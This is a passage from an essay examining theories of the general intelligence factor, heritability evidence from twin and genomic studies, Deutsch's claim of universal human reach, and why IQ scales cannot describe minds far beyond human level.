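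Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with uncorrelated limits on 16 abilities, but let the abilities strengthen one another. The final abilities correlated about 0.5 with one another, and one factor fitted them well. The result was almost the same when the researchers removed this interaction and correlated the limits instead, to imitate a common cause. With neither the interaction nor correlated limits, there was no general factor.

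In the mutualist model, two people can have the same g score for different reasons. One may have an unusually high limit on how far memory can develop, and the other an unusually high limit for language. The model also explains why tests of infants predict adult intelligence poorly, since the starting levels of abilities don't affect the levels they finally reach. Some direct evidence supports the model. Young people with larger vocabularies later improve more at reasoning puzzles, and those who are better at the puzzles later gain more vocabulary.

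But the amount of help, M, has to fall within a fairly narrow range. With 16 abilities, growth never levels off if M is above about 0.067, and the correlations almost vanish if M is close to zero. Van der Maas and colleagues chose 0.05 for their demonstration and didn't derive it from measurements of children.

### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway think that tests overlap mainly in their demands on executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and suppressing a tempting wrong answer. One of their examples is the series 2, 4, 8, followed by a choice of 9, 12, 14 or 20. Most people immediately think of 16, which isn't an option. The arithmetic is easy, but they have to drop the doubling rule and notice that the gaps could be 2, 4 and 6, which makes the answer 14.

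In this theory, strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. To get an item right, a person must succeed at both its executive part and its specific part, so the chance of a correct answer is the product of the two chances. For example, a woman might have a 95% chance on the verbal part of one item, a 60% chance on the spatial part of another and a 50% chance on the executive part of each. She would get the verbal item right 47.5% of the time and the spatial item 30% of the time. If her executive chance rose to 95%, these figures would rise to about 90% and 57%, so her weaker executive ability had partly hidden her verbal ability.

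This would explain why g accounts for more of the variance among people with low scores than among people with high ones. Frequent failures of executive processes determine a person's results on every test, while specific talents have more influence when such failures are rare.

Experiments by the neuroscientist John Duncan support the idea of a bottleneck. People watched two streams of letters and digits on a screen and read out the letters from one side. A symbol then told them which side to watch for the rest of the trial. Some ignored the symbol, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Almost everyone who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a test of fluid intelligence made this error, but hardly anyone who scored above average did.

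Kovacs and Conway regard g as a summary of the overlap, not its cause. They compare it to socioeconomic status, an index that researchers calculate from measures such as income and education but that doesn't cause a person's income. In a later article, Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude from this that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities, not a measurement of a general one. Their theory still comes close to proposing a common cause, since it attributes much of the overlap to a small set of executive processes. The main difference is that they think there are several such processes, citing the low correlations among tasks meant to measure them.

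More than one of the four explanations could be true, and Kovacs and Conway leave room in their model for both mutualism and white matter. The explanations have different implications for building a better mind. If g has one cause, improving that property should improve every ability. If Thomson was right, a designer would have to improve thousands of separate elements. Under mutualism, progress in one area would spread to others, and under process overlap, the quickest gains would come from widening the bottleneck. But each theory explains differences among existing people, and a property that hardly varies among them could matter more than any of the causes these theories propose.

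### Gould, Gardner and Shalizi

The best-known attack on g is *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. He accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a physical thing. He argued that a strong general factor does not prove a common cause. His own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies had all risen over the previous ten years, so they would also yield a strong general factor. He also argued that g depends on an arbitrary choice of method. Correlations fix the positions of tests relative to one another, but not the axes used to describe them, and Thurstone had made g disappear by rotating the axes towards clusters of similar tests.

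Gould was right that factor analysis cannot by itself show that g is a thing. His point about axes is weaker. Thurstone's axes describe the tests well only if they are allowed to correlate, and g reappears in their correlations. A psychologist can choose not to extract g, but the axes still correlate. Tredoux also replies that Thomson's elements are as hypothetical as g, so anyone who objects to one hypothetical entity should object even more to thousands.

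In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the psychologist Howard Gardner argued that people have several relatively independent intelligences, including linguistic, musical, spatial and bodily ones. His evidence included child prodigies and people who had lost one ability through brain damage but kept others. In the mutualism model, his view would mean that abilities help only others of the same kind, so test scores would form separate groups and there would be no g.

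In *Beyond g* (2006), Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's intelligences. The linguistic, logical and spatial tests all had substantial loadings on g, so these abilities are not independent of one another. The musical and bodily tests had weaker loadings, which gives Gardner a better case for the independence of those abilities. Musical ability still correlated 0.63 with classics in Spearman's preparatory school, however. Gardner's evidence from brain damage is sound and shows that abilities have separate mechanisms in the brain, but such abilities can still correlate across people.

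Shalizi's essay contains the most technical criticism. If all the tests in a set correlate positively with each other, algebra guarantees a general factor on which they all load positively, so finding one provides no evidence beyond the correlations. A large factor is not impressive either. When Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, the leading factor described 47% of the variance on average. He also thinks the correlations are partly circular evidence, because psychologists accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, and then cite the correlations as evidence for g.

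Kovacs and Conway accept the algebra. For them, the positive manifold is the fact that needs explaining, and g is only another way of describing it. But the algebra doesn't guarantee that the correlations will be positive, and Shalizi programmed his computer to produce positive ones. Human test scores could have shown a trade-off instead, with good readers tending to be bad at mental rotation.

Kovacs and Conway reject the circularity objection. Psychologists who study working memory never required their tasks to correlate, but the tasks all correlate positively anyway. Test designers also try hard to make tests that measure only one ability, but the overlap remains. Johnson and colleagues' results also make circularity less likely, although the designers of their batteries shared a tradition.

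*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, treats the simulation with thousands of abilities as Shalizi's rival theory of intelligence, although Shalizi had said explicitly that it wasn't a serious account of how thought works. A LessWrong post with the same title as his essay, *g, a Statistical Myth*, defends him on this point, but adds that his case would be stronger if he had a believable theory of thought that fitted the data without anything like g. Mutualism is the closest candidate so far. Shalizi compares the argument for g to reading the time from a stopped watch, which may be right but is no evidence of what time it is.

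### What everybody shares

Every statistic in this research is calculated from differences between people, so none of them measure what people have in common. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's vocabulary score would not change the test's correlations with other tests or its loading on g. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still reason and remember but would have no g, because there would be nobody to differ from. A thousand exact copies of Einstein would also have no g factor, because they would not differ from each other.

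A test can require an ability that does not contribute to differences in scores. Kovacs and Conway describe a visual puzzle that nobody can solve reliably without telling red, green and yellow apart. People with normal sight all see the colours well enough, so colour vision explains none of the differences in their scores, and a factor analyst who had only those scores could not discover that the puzzle required it. If some of the people tested had impaired colour vision, it could become one of the most important sources of variance.

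Deutsch's explanatory universality would be invisible in the same way. If every healthy adult is a universal explainer, that shared ability would contribute nothing to g, however important it is. The positive manifold would still exist, because universal explainers could differ in memory, speed, attention, knowledge or interest. A large g factor is therefore evidence neither for nor against Deutsch's claim. We would see the same correlations if all human minds shared a limit they could never get past.

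For the same reason, g can't show how much better than humans a mind could be. The four tests in the example would have the same loadings whether the best person alive were close to the highest performance physics allows or far below it. A high score on g also can't measure how far someone is above a chimpanzee, because no chimpanzee took the tests and the method leaves out almost everything that distinguishes the two species.

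## Whether people differ in degree or in kind

The g factor can't show whether everyone has the same reach. Patel tested the idea more directly in his interview with Deutsch by asking whether the village idiot could produce the theory of quantum computing if he wanted to. He cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, which put 21–24% of Americans at the lowest of its five levels. According to Patel, people at this level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If they couldn't explain quantum computing either, he suggested, the theory of universal explainers would fail.

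Deutsch answered that a problem affecting 24% of the population is "definitely not hardware". He blamed software, meaning the knowledge, interests and culture in a person's mind. He thought that some people have brain damage so severe that they can't do what an ape can do, and that they would need hardware repairs. Everyone else could learn to read a driving licence if they wanted to enough, though they might have to learn a lot else first. Someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear would need to get used to thinking in terms of logic before they could understand quantum computing. But a person from an equally scientific culture who lacked only English would, after learning it, find the subject as easy as anyone else.

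The survey supports Patel less than he thought. Its report, *Adult Literacy in America* (Kirsch and colleagues, 1993), lists both of his examples among the easiest tasks, and many people at the lowest level could do them. A third of the people at that level were 65 or older, nearly a fifth had trouble seeing print, and a quarter were immigrants, many of whom may still have been learning English.

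Deutsch's inference is no better, because a common difference between people can be physical rather than a matter of culture or interest. About a third of the world's people, for example, are short-sighted, usually because their eyeballs are slightly too long. Brains could likewise vary in ways that affect learning without being damaged.

Patel also asked whether "hardware" just meant genetic influences. Deutsch said that software can be genetic too, in the sense that it is there at the beginning, but that this doesn't mean it can't change. This makes his position harder to test, since he could attribute almost any genetic finding to software. According to the podcast episode *Universality and IQ*, Brett Hall makes the stronger claim that universality gives everyone an equal capacity to learn. That claim is about performance, so evidence can count against it.

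### Twins in different homes

Patel next cited identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. If the twins often grew up in different countries as well, it is hard to see how culture could have made them so alike.

Such studies estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, in one population and its environments, that goes with genetic differences. The best known is the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. Bouchard, Lykken and colleagues (1990), in *Sources of human psychological differences*, divide the variance of a trait into three parts:

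total variance = genetic variance + environmental variance + measurement error

If we set the total variance at 1, the correlation between identical twins who grow up together is the genetic part plus the part due to their shared environment. If the twins grow up apart, in homes no more alike than any two homes, only the genetic part remains, so the correlation directly estimates heritability.

The Minnesota team gave each twin about 50 hours of tests and interviews, with different examiners testing the two twins in separate rooms at the same time. The twins' scores on three measures of IQ, each taken from 42 to 48 pairs, correlated at 0.69, 0.78 and 0.78. Averages from this study and three earlier ones ranged from 0.64 to 0.74. Patel's 0.8 is the highest of these correlations, rounded up. The correlations fell as the study grew. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 "Minnesota Study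 of Twins Reared Apart"*, gives later correlations of 0.62 on the Wechsler IQ test and 0.55 on Raven's matrices, based on 74 pairs.

If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, a correlation of r implies an average gap of 30 × √((1 − r)/π) points within a pair:

| Pairs | Correlation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twins raised together, mostly children | 0.86 | 6.3 points |
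| Identical twins raised apart, Patel's figure | 0.80 | 7.6 points |
| Identical twins raised apart, four studies up to 1990 | about 0.70 | 9.3 points |
| Identical twins raised apart, later Minnesota figure | 0.62 | 10.4 points |
| Fraternal twins raised apart, later Minnesota figure | 0.50 | 12.0 points |
| Strangers | 0 | 16.9 points |

Joseph's main objection concerns the fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The identical pairs correlated at 0.62. If genes alone made separated twins alike, the fraternal pairs should have correlated about half as strongly, at 0.31, but they correlated at 0.50. The difference between 0.62 and 0.50 could easily be due to chance, and Joseph concludes that the study found no reliable evidence that IQ is heritable. He also objects that the 1990 article left out the fraternal twins. Bouchard and colleagues gave limited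 space and a small sample of 30 pairs as the reasons, but around the same time they published other results from 25 to 31 fraternal pairs.

The complaint is fair, but the conclusion is too strong. Doubling the difference between the two correlations gives another estimate of heritability, 2 × (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.24. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ±0.5, so the comparison is consistent with a heritability of either zero or 0.7.

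Critics also doubt that the twins were really raised apart. Of the 75 pairs in the three earlier studies, Joseph counts 56 who had contact while growing up and 42 in which a family member took in at least one twin. The Minnesota twins had spent an average of five months together before their separation, and some had known each other for years when they were tested. The mathematician David Bessis, in *Twins reared apart do not exist*, adds that all of them had shared a womb, and often the family crisis that led to the separation. In *The 2023 Cremieux Reared-Apart Twin IQ Figure*, Joseph points out that twins also share a birth date, which would make their scores more alike because average scores rose over the century. The Minnesota team's correction for age should have removed most of that effect.

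Bouchard and colleagues had checked for some of these problems. Pairs with more contact were not noticeably more alike, and the similarity of the adoptive homes on any one measure could explain at most about 0.03 of the correlation. In his reply to Joseph, *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2023), Bouchard reports that the 39 most thoroughly separated pairs in the older studies had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for all 82 pairs. He also cites a Swedish study that compared identical and fraternal twins, raised together and apart, and estimated heritability at 0.81. These checks provide little evidence about the effects of sharing a womb, but they make it unlikely that contact or similar homes explain most of the resemblance.

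Schooling may explain some of the differences that remain. Horvath and Fabricant (2025), in *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart*, collected data on 87 pairs with known educational histories. The Brighter Side's *New identical twin research upends the nature vs. nurture debate* reports that twins with very different schooling differed by 15.1 IQ points on average, almost as much as strangers. Their scores still correlated at 0.56, whereas strangers' scores don't correlate. Only ten pairs had very different schooling, and in some of them one twin may have stayed at school longer because they were abler.

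### Faces, parents and siblings' genes

Deutsch also gave Patel a different reply. He suggested that IQ might depend on some unidentified aspect of how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Parents might respond to some feature of the child's appearance without realising it. Identical twins raised apart would share that feature, so both sets of parents would treat them alike. Genes would then affect IQ through other people's reactions. Patel objected that researchers had never found such a feature, although it would have to be clear enough for unrelated parents to respond to it in the same way.

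Bouchard mentions a study that found no meaningful similarity in personality between unrelated people who look alike. This counts a little against Deutsch's suggestion, though the study was not about IQ. Genome-wide association studies provide a better test. Researchers compare many thousands of people at millions of places in the genome and look for variants that are slightly more common among people with higher scores. They can then add up a person's variants to make a polygenic score, which predicts the trait with modest accuracy.

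Such predictions can mislead, because parents who pass on certain variants may also own more books or live in areas with better schools. Researchers can remove most of this problem by comparing siblings. As *Personality Genomics* explains, chance determines which of a parent's two copies of a stretch of DNA each child receives, so the comparison resembles a randomised experiment. If the sibling who got more favourable variants also tends to score higher, the parents' income can't be the reason.

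Many of the earlier estimates shrank in these comparisons. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* reports that a polygenic score for cognitive ability predicted school achievement over a third less strongly within families. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, a large Norwegian project, found 26 variants associated with educational achievement, but only one still met the project's strict standard after researchers accounted for the parents' genes. Part of that drop occurred because the margins of error were 37% larger.

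Some effect remains, however. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, studied 4,968 British children and their parents' genes. After adjustment for the parents' genes, the children's own variants still predicted their IQ, less strongly than before but increasingly as the children grew up. The researchers also found that, among rare variants that damage genes, those in genes active in the brain contributed more than their share to the link with lower IQ. Deutsch's theory about appearance gives no reason to expect this larger contribution.

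The size of the genetic contribution is still in dispute. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. It put the heritability of fluid intelligence at 0.33, compared with 0.41 based on the resemblance between relatives in the same database. Both figures are well below Bouchard's 0.70. But the test was a two-minute quiz, and when people retake it some years later, their two scores correlate at only about 0.65. If we treat the rest as measurement error, the heritability of the stable part of the score is 0.33/0.65, or about 0.5. However, whole-genome estimates from unrelated people can still include some effects of parents and places, which would make the true figure lower.

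According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, both sides think this study has settled the matter but disagree about which side won. Any heritability figure in the range they defend would contradict the claim that all healthy brains have the same capacity to learn, unless the genes work only by changing what people care about.

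### Why the spread is smooth

No single common genetic variant makes much difference to intelligence. In a study of about three million people, Okbay and colleagues (2022) found 3,952 variants associated with years of schooling, but a typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of school.

The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1918 that many small genetic effects add up to a smooth spread. Suppose that 1,000 variants affect IQ equally, that everyone inherits two copies of each gene involved, and that each copy has a 50% chance of being the helpful version. A person's total is like the number of heads in 2,000 coin tosses. The average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is about 22, so roughly two people in three have between 978 and 1,022 helpful copies. If heritability is 0.5, each helpful copy adds about half an IQ point. Someone with a rare genetic advantage of three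 standard deviations has about 1,067 helpful copies, and differs from the average person only in having more of them. Differences in upbringing and luck blur the half-point steps between totals.

Many small causes can together produce an all-or-nothing effect. Many genes and other factors each slightly raise the risk of a cleft lip, but the two sides of a baby's lip either join or don't. So the genetics of intelligence makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that healthy people fall into two distinct kinds.

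Brain size also varies smoothly. Patel mentioned a correlation of 0.3 between skull size and IQ, close to the 0.33 that Michael McDaniel found for brain volume in a 2005 meta-analysis. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) included many unpublished results from 148 samples and got 0.24. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates (2017) gave priority to studies with thorough intelligence tests and argued for a figure near 0.4, which Kovacs and Conway use. At 0.24, brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variance in intelligence. Even that counts against the view that hardware matters only when it is defective, although a correlation this weak is almost useless for judging individuals. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, but their average scores are about the same.

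### Adoption, school and rising scores

Deutsch's claim that people can change is better supported. Adoption studies show this, though they also show the influence of genes. *Genetics and Learning* gives a correlation of around zero for adopted children, so growing up in the same home appears to do little to make unrelated people alike in IQ. But the University of Virginia's *IQ of Children in Better-Educated Households is Higher, Study Indicates* describes lasting gains from adoption in a study by Kenneth Kendler, Eric Turkheimer and colleagues (2015). The study compared 436 pairs of Swedish brothers, one raised by his biological parents and the other by adoptive parents, who were usually better educated. At about 18, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher on average.

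These results are compatible because adding the same number of points to every adopted child's score leaves the correlations unchanged, including those with the children's biological parents.

Schooling has a similar effect. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. It included only studies that could separate the effect of school on intelligence from the tendency of intelligent people to stay at school. Some used changes in the law, such as a rise in the school-leaving age that meant people born just after a cut-off date had to stay an extra year. Others compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who were almost the same age but a school year apart.

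| Method | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| Taking account of earlier test scores | 1.2 points |
| Changes in school-leaving laws | 2.1 points |
| Birthdays near the cut-off for starting school | 5.2 points |

The average gain from an extra year of schooling was 3.4 points, and some gains lasted into old age. Nobody knows whether the effects of successive years simply add up. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) found that schooling seemed to improve particular skills rather than g. This hardly matters for Deutsch's argument, because by better software he means better skills.

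The largest known change is the rise in average scores across generations, called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, who reported gains in 14 countries in 1987. Young Dutch men tested by the army on the same reasoning puzzles scored about 20 IQ points higher in 1982 than in 1952. In data from 31 countries and nearly four million people, Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) found an average rise of about three points a decade over a century. Fluid intelligence rose about twice as fast as crystallized intelligence.

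Genes can't change fast enough to produce such gains. Scores have since fallen in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the scores of Norwegian men rose and then fell across birth years, even among brothers, so the cause must be something in the environment that changes over time.

Flynn's own explanation is close to Deutsch's. He thought people a century ago were no less able to cope with daily life but weren't used to sorting things into abstract categories or reasoning about imaginary cases. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while the answer that scores points today is that both are mammals.

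### Heritable traits can change

High heritability and large gains can go together because heritability is the ratio of genetic variance to total variance. Suppose the genetic and environmental variances are both 100, which makes heritability 50%. If a country gave all its children equally good schools and the environmental variance fell to 25, heritability would rise to 100/125, or 80%, although no gene had changed. Bouchard and colleagues similarly argue that because most American boys have similar chances to play baseball, the remaining differences in skill should be highly heritable.

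Heritability also doesn't limit how much a trait can change across a whole population. Wainschtein and colleagues put the heritability of height at 0.71, but South Korean women born in 1996 are about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier. Phenylketonuria, an entirely genetic condition, is an even clearer case. Children with it can't break down one component of protein, which builds up and usually causes severe intellectual disability. A special diet from soon after birth prevents most of the harm.

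Estimates also apply only to the population they came from. The Minnesota sample included few people who had grown up in real poverty and nobody with an IQ of 70 or below, and Bouchard and colleagues warned against applying their figure to severe disadvantage. In 2003 Turkheimer and colleagues found that genes explained most of the variance in IQ among seven-year-old American twins from well-off families but very little among twins from poor ones. Later studies have found a weaker version of this pattern in the United States and no such pattern in Western Europe or Australia.

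Genes may also work through the environments that people choose. In Walker's dialogue, Pinker suggests that a clever child may spend more time in libraries and stay longer at school. This could help explain why heritability rises with age, since adults have more freedom than children to choose their surroundings. William Dickens and Flynn (2001) built a mathematical model of the process. In their model, a small genetic advantage leads to more practice and better company, which increase the advantage and so lead to still more practice. The whole result appears as a genetic effect in twin studies, although most of it came through the environment.

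When Walker asked whether heritability limits universal explainers, Deutsch replied, "It would if it was true." Deutsch thinks the usual debate about genes and environment misses a third cause, creativity. His example is the tennis player Michael Chang, who was much shorter than most of his rivals. Deutsch imagines that Chang may have thought more about the game because of his height and so become better than taller players.

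This is a reasonable account of how one person becomes good at something, and it fits the model of Dickens and Flynn. But if creativity often led people in directions unrelated to their genes and upbringing, identical twins who grew up together would often have very different scores. Their scores correlate at 0.86, which leaves only 14% of the variance for everything that makes them differ, and Bouchard and colleagues estimate that measurement error accounts for about 10%. Twins differ more in adulthood, and a few differ a great deal. *Genome-Wide DNA Methylation and Gene Expression Analyses of Monozygotic Twins* describes a Japanese project with 240 identical pairs, which studied 17 with gaps of 15 to 45 points. Creativity might explain some of these cases, but it can't explain why most twins are so similar unless their genes also influence what they choose to think about.

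### Looking for a break

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric methods to test whether a trait divides people into categories or forms a continuum. In one method, researchers give people three tests, sort them into narrow bands by their scores on the first, and measure how strongly scores on the other two vary together within each band. If there are two kinds of people, the lowest band consists almost entirely of one kind and the highest almost entirely of the other. Some bands in between contain a mixture, and in those the other two scores vary together because one kind of person does better on both tests.

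If a fraction p of the people in a band belong to the higher group, and the groups differ by d on each of the other two tests, the mixture adds p(1 − p)d² to the covariance of those tests, which measures how far they vary together. When d is 2, this is 1 in a band split equally between the groups, but only 0.19 where one group makes up 5%. Two categories therefore produce a peak in covariance across the bands, whereas a simple continuum produces a flat line.

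Psychologists have mostly applied such methods to personality and mental disorders. Nick Haslam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 317 results and found that those favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring categories by five to one. For intelligence, g accounts for more of the variance among low scorers, so the line would slope downwards as scores rise rather than peak. But the method can only find a boundary within the sample, so testing people can't show whether a sharp boundary separates them from apes.

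There is a real break at the low end of human scores. A bell curve predicts that about 4 people in 10,000 have an IQ below 50, but surveys find about ten times as many. Many of the extra cases have a single large cause, such as the additional chromosome in Down syndrome, the faulty gene in fragile X syndrome or an injury at birth.

Abraham Reichenberg and colleagues (2016) found further evidence in a study of more than a million pairs of siblings in Sweden. The siblings of people with mild intellectual disability had an average IQ of about 85, as we would expect if the family had fewer of the common genetic variants that raise IQ. The siblings of people with severe disability averaged about 100. Severe disability therefore usually comes from something the rest of the family doesn't have, while mild disability is mostly the lower end of ordinary variation.

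Deutsch expected roughly this kind of break, since he made an exception for brain defects. But even here there is no sharp line between the causes. Malawsky and colleagues found that rare damaging variants were most strongly associated with IQ among low scorers, and that the association weakened as children grew older. Some parents of severely affected children carry the same variant but seem unaffected.

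Researchers have not found a difference in kind between the most intelligent people and everyone else. *Thinking positively* reports a study of Swedish conscripts that compared twins and siblings with very high scores to the rest. The same genetic and environmental factors explained both high intelligence and ordinary differences, so very high intelligence doesn't appear to have separate causes.

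A popular idea about achievement does involve a threshold. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell wrote that IQ points above about 120 seem to bring no measurable advantage in life. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, is a good test of this claim. It gave the SAT, a university entrance exam, to children of about 13 who had already scored near the top of ordinary school tests. The SAT was hard enough to show differences between them that the easier tests could not.

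Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2005) followed up 1,975 participants from the top 1%, which on an IQ scale starts at about 135. Twenty years later, those who had scored higher at 13 were more likely to have doctorates, patents, high incomes and permanent posts at leading universities. Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) found that higher scorers produced more patents and scientific publications than lower scorers with the same degrees, so qualifications alone didn't explain the difference. Among 320 participants who had scored in the top 0.01%, 44% had doctorates by the age of 38, compared with about 2% of Americans generally.

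High scorers may also have had keener parents or better teachers, and many participants with very high scores did nothing unusual. Still, if ability stopped mattering above an IQ of 120, differences in scores within the top 1% should not have predicted anything. Matt Brown, Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) also found no point at which more ability stopped helping, in four large groups of people spanning the whole range of ability.

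### What remains of equal reach

The evidence contradicts Deutsch's statements about performance. People from the same culture don't all find quantum computing equally easy, and neither do siblings from the same home, who differ by about 12 IQ points on average. Ordinary variation in brains and genes contributes to such differences, even among people without brain damage. The evidence also contradicts Hall's claim that people have an equal capacity to learn, if capacity means how much they learn from the same teaching. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* compares that claim to saying that all Turing-complete computers are equally capable.

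The studies don't refute the claim about reach, because none of them gave anyone unlimited time. Suppose one student needs three years to understand quantum computing and another would need ninety. The second will never do it, as every test would correctly predict, but she could still have the same reach as the first. The gains from school and the Flynn effect support Deutsch a little, since they show that a low score at one time or place is a poor guide to what people could eventually learn.

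It is hard to imagine an experiment that fits into a human lifetime and would count against Deutsch's claim. If a healthy adult studied quantum computing for twenty years and still didn't understand it, he could say, perhaps correctly, that she needed another twenty, that she didn't really want to learn it or that her existing ideas weren't ready for it.

Disability is a harder case for Deutsch. He told Patel that below some level of dysfunction a person couldn't learn to read a driving licence, but that around the borderline "there's not that much difference" between people. If reach is all or nothing, two people on either side of that line could have almost the same brains and test scores, yet only one could in principle understand everything. Computers do allow such jumps, since one extra instruction can make a simple machine universal. But Deutsch has no theory of what the equivalent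 would be in a brain, and nothing about the people near the line shows where it is. Many people with Down syndrome score around 50 on IQ tests and still tell stories, make jokes and explain why they did something. They pass Deutsch's own test of universality, storytelling around a campfire, so he would have to say that they have the same reach as Einstein.

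## What an IQ score measures and where its scale ends

An IQ score is a person's rank among others of the same age, converted into a number. It isn't an amount of intelligence, so a score of 100 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 50. This makes IQ useful for comparing people with one another, but of little use for describing a mind that outperforms all of them.

### From ranks to scores

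The first IQ scores were quotients. Psychologists divided a child's mental age (the age at which the average child did equally well) by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 200. Marilyn vos Savant, whom the Guinness Book of Records once listed for the highest IQ, scored 228 by this method because at ten she had a mental age of 22 years and 10 months. The method makes no sense for adults, because a 40-year-old would have to perform like an average 80-year-old to score 200.

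Modern publishers give each new test to a norm sample, a group that resembles the population as closely as they can manage. Lenhard, Lenhard and Gary (2019), in *Continuous norming of psychometric tests*, describe the usual next step. The publisher works out what share p of an age group scored below a given raw score, and then converts that share to a position on a bell curve:

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

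Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a share p of a bell curve lies below.

| Share of the age group scoring lower | Standard deviations from the average | IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | −2 | 70 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 |
| 84.1% | +1 | 115 |
| 97.7% | +2 | 130 |
| 99.87% | +3 | 145 |

The conversion produces a bell curve whatever the raw scores look like. Wealth, for example, is extremely unequal, but a "wealth quotient" calculated from ranks would follow a bell curve, with the median person at 100 and the richest of 8.2 billion people at about 195. If the richest person's fortune doubled, their score would not change.

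The bell shape of IQ scores is therefore no evidence of how widely ability itself varies, so we can't use it to decide whether Einstein belongs close to the village idiot, as Yudkowsky thinks, or far to the right of him, as Hofstadter thought. Fisher's result about many small genetic effects is a separate reason to expect roughly a bell curve, but only on the scale on which those effects add up, and nobody knows whether that is the scale of IQ points.

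Norm samples are also small. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the best-known test for adults, was normed on 2,200 people, with at most 200 in each age band. The best of 200 people is in the top 0.5%, which corresponds to an IQ of about 139, so higher scores depend on statistical smoothing and extrapolation. Lenhard and colleagues found that some common smoothing methods were biased at the extremes. Dividing a sample by age can distort even ordinary scores. *Continuous Norming Approaches* points out that a child can gain six IQ points by ageing a month, purely because of how the publisher made the tables.

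### Why nobody is twice as intelligent

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences but the zero is arbitrary. 20 °C is therefore not twice as hot as 10 °C, as converting them to 68 °F and 50 °F shows. A ratio scale, such as length, has a real zero, so one length can be twice another in any unit.

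IQ is not a ratio scale, because a score of zero does not mean an absence of intelligence. An IQ of 140 is twice the number 70, but it does not represent twice the intelligence. If psychologists had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, instead of 100 and 15, the same two people would score 767 and 300, and the higher score would be more than two and a half times the lower.

It is less clear whether IQ is an interval scale. Riot IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), from a test publisher, follows Arthur Jensen in treating it as one, so that the gap between 80 and 90 equals the gap between 110 and 120. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh preferred the more cautious view that it is ordinal, meaning that scores only rank people. Going from 100 to 110 means overtaking about 25 people in every 100, while going from 150 to 160 means overtaking about 4 in every 10,000. The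 two steps would be equal amounts of ability if ability followed a bell curve, but test makers assume that curve when they construct the scores.

### An IQ of 200, 1,000 or 10,000

An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion scores that high, and only about 8 billion people are alive. If everyone in the world took the same test and were scored by rank, the top scorer would get about 195. No data on human performance could therefore show that someone's score should be 200 rather than 250.

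People nevertheless use much larger numbers for machines. In 2017 Masayoshi Son, the head of the technology investor SoftBank, predicted a computer with an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, or one person in about 10⁷⁸⁴, whereas the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An IQ of 10,000 would be one person in a number with more than 94,000 digits. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that if somebody established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually do.

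The physicist Stephen Hsu estimated in *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014) that if about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, a person with the favourable version of every one would be roughly 100 standard deviations above average, an IQ of more than 1,000. He got this figure by adding up the variants' effects, so it doesn't require an impossibly large population. But it assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived. The same arithmetic for height gives a person about eight metres tall, but the human skeleton and heart would fail well before that height. Hsu doubted that IQ scores mean anything in this range.

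None of this rules out a mind far above the human level. An IQ score couldn't measure such a mind, just as a thermometer marked up to 50 °C can't measure the temperature of a furnace.

### Measuring without a population

Some mental measurements don't depend on anybody's rank. The most important come from item response theory, which describes how a person's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a correct answer. Its simplest version is the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

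P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A person's ability, θ, and an item's difficulty, b, are on the same scale. When they are equal, the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If Ann has an ability of 2, her chance is e/(1 + e), or 73%, on an item with a difficulty of 1, and 5% on an item with a difficulty of 5.

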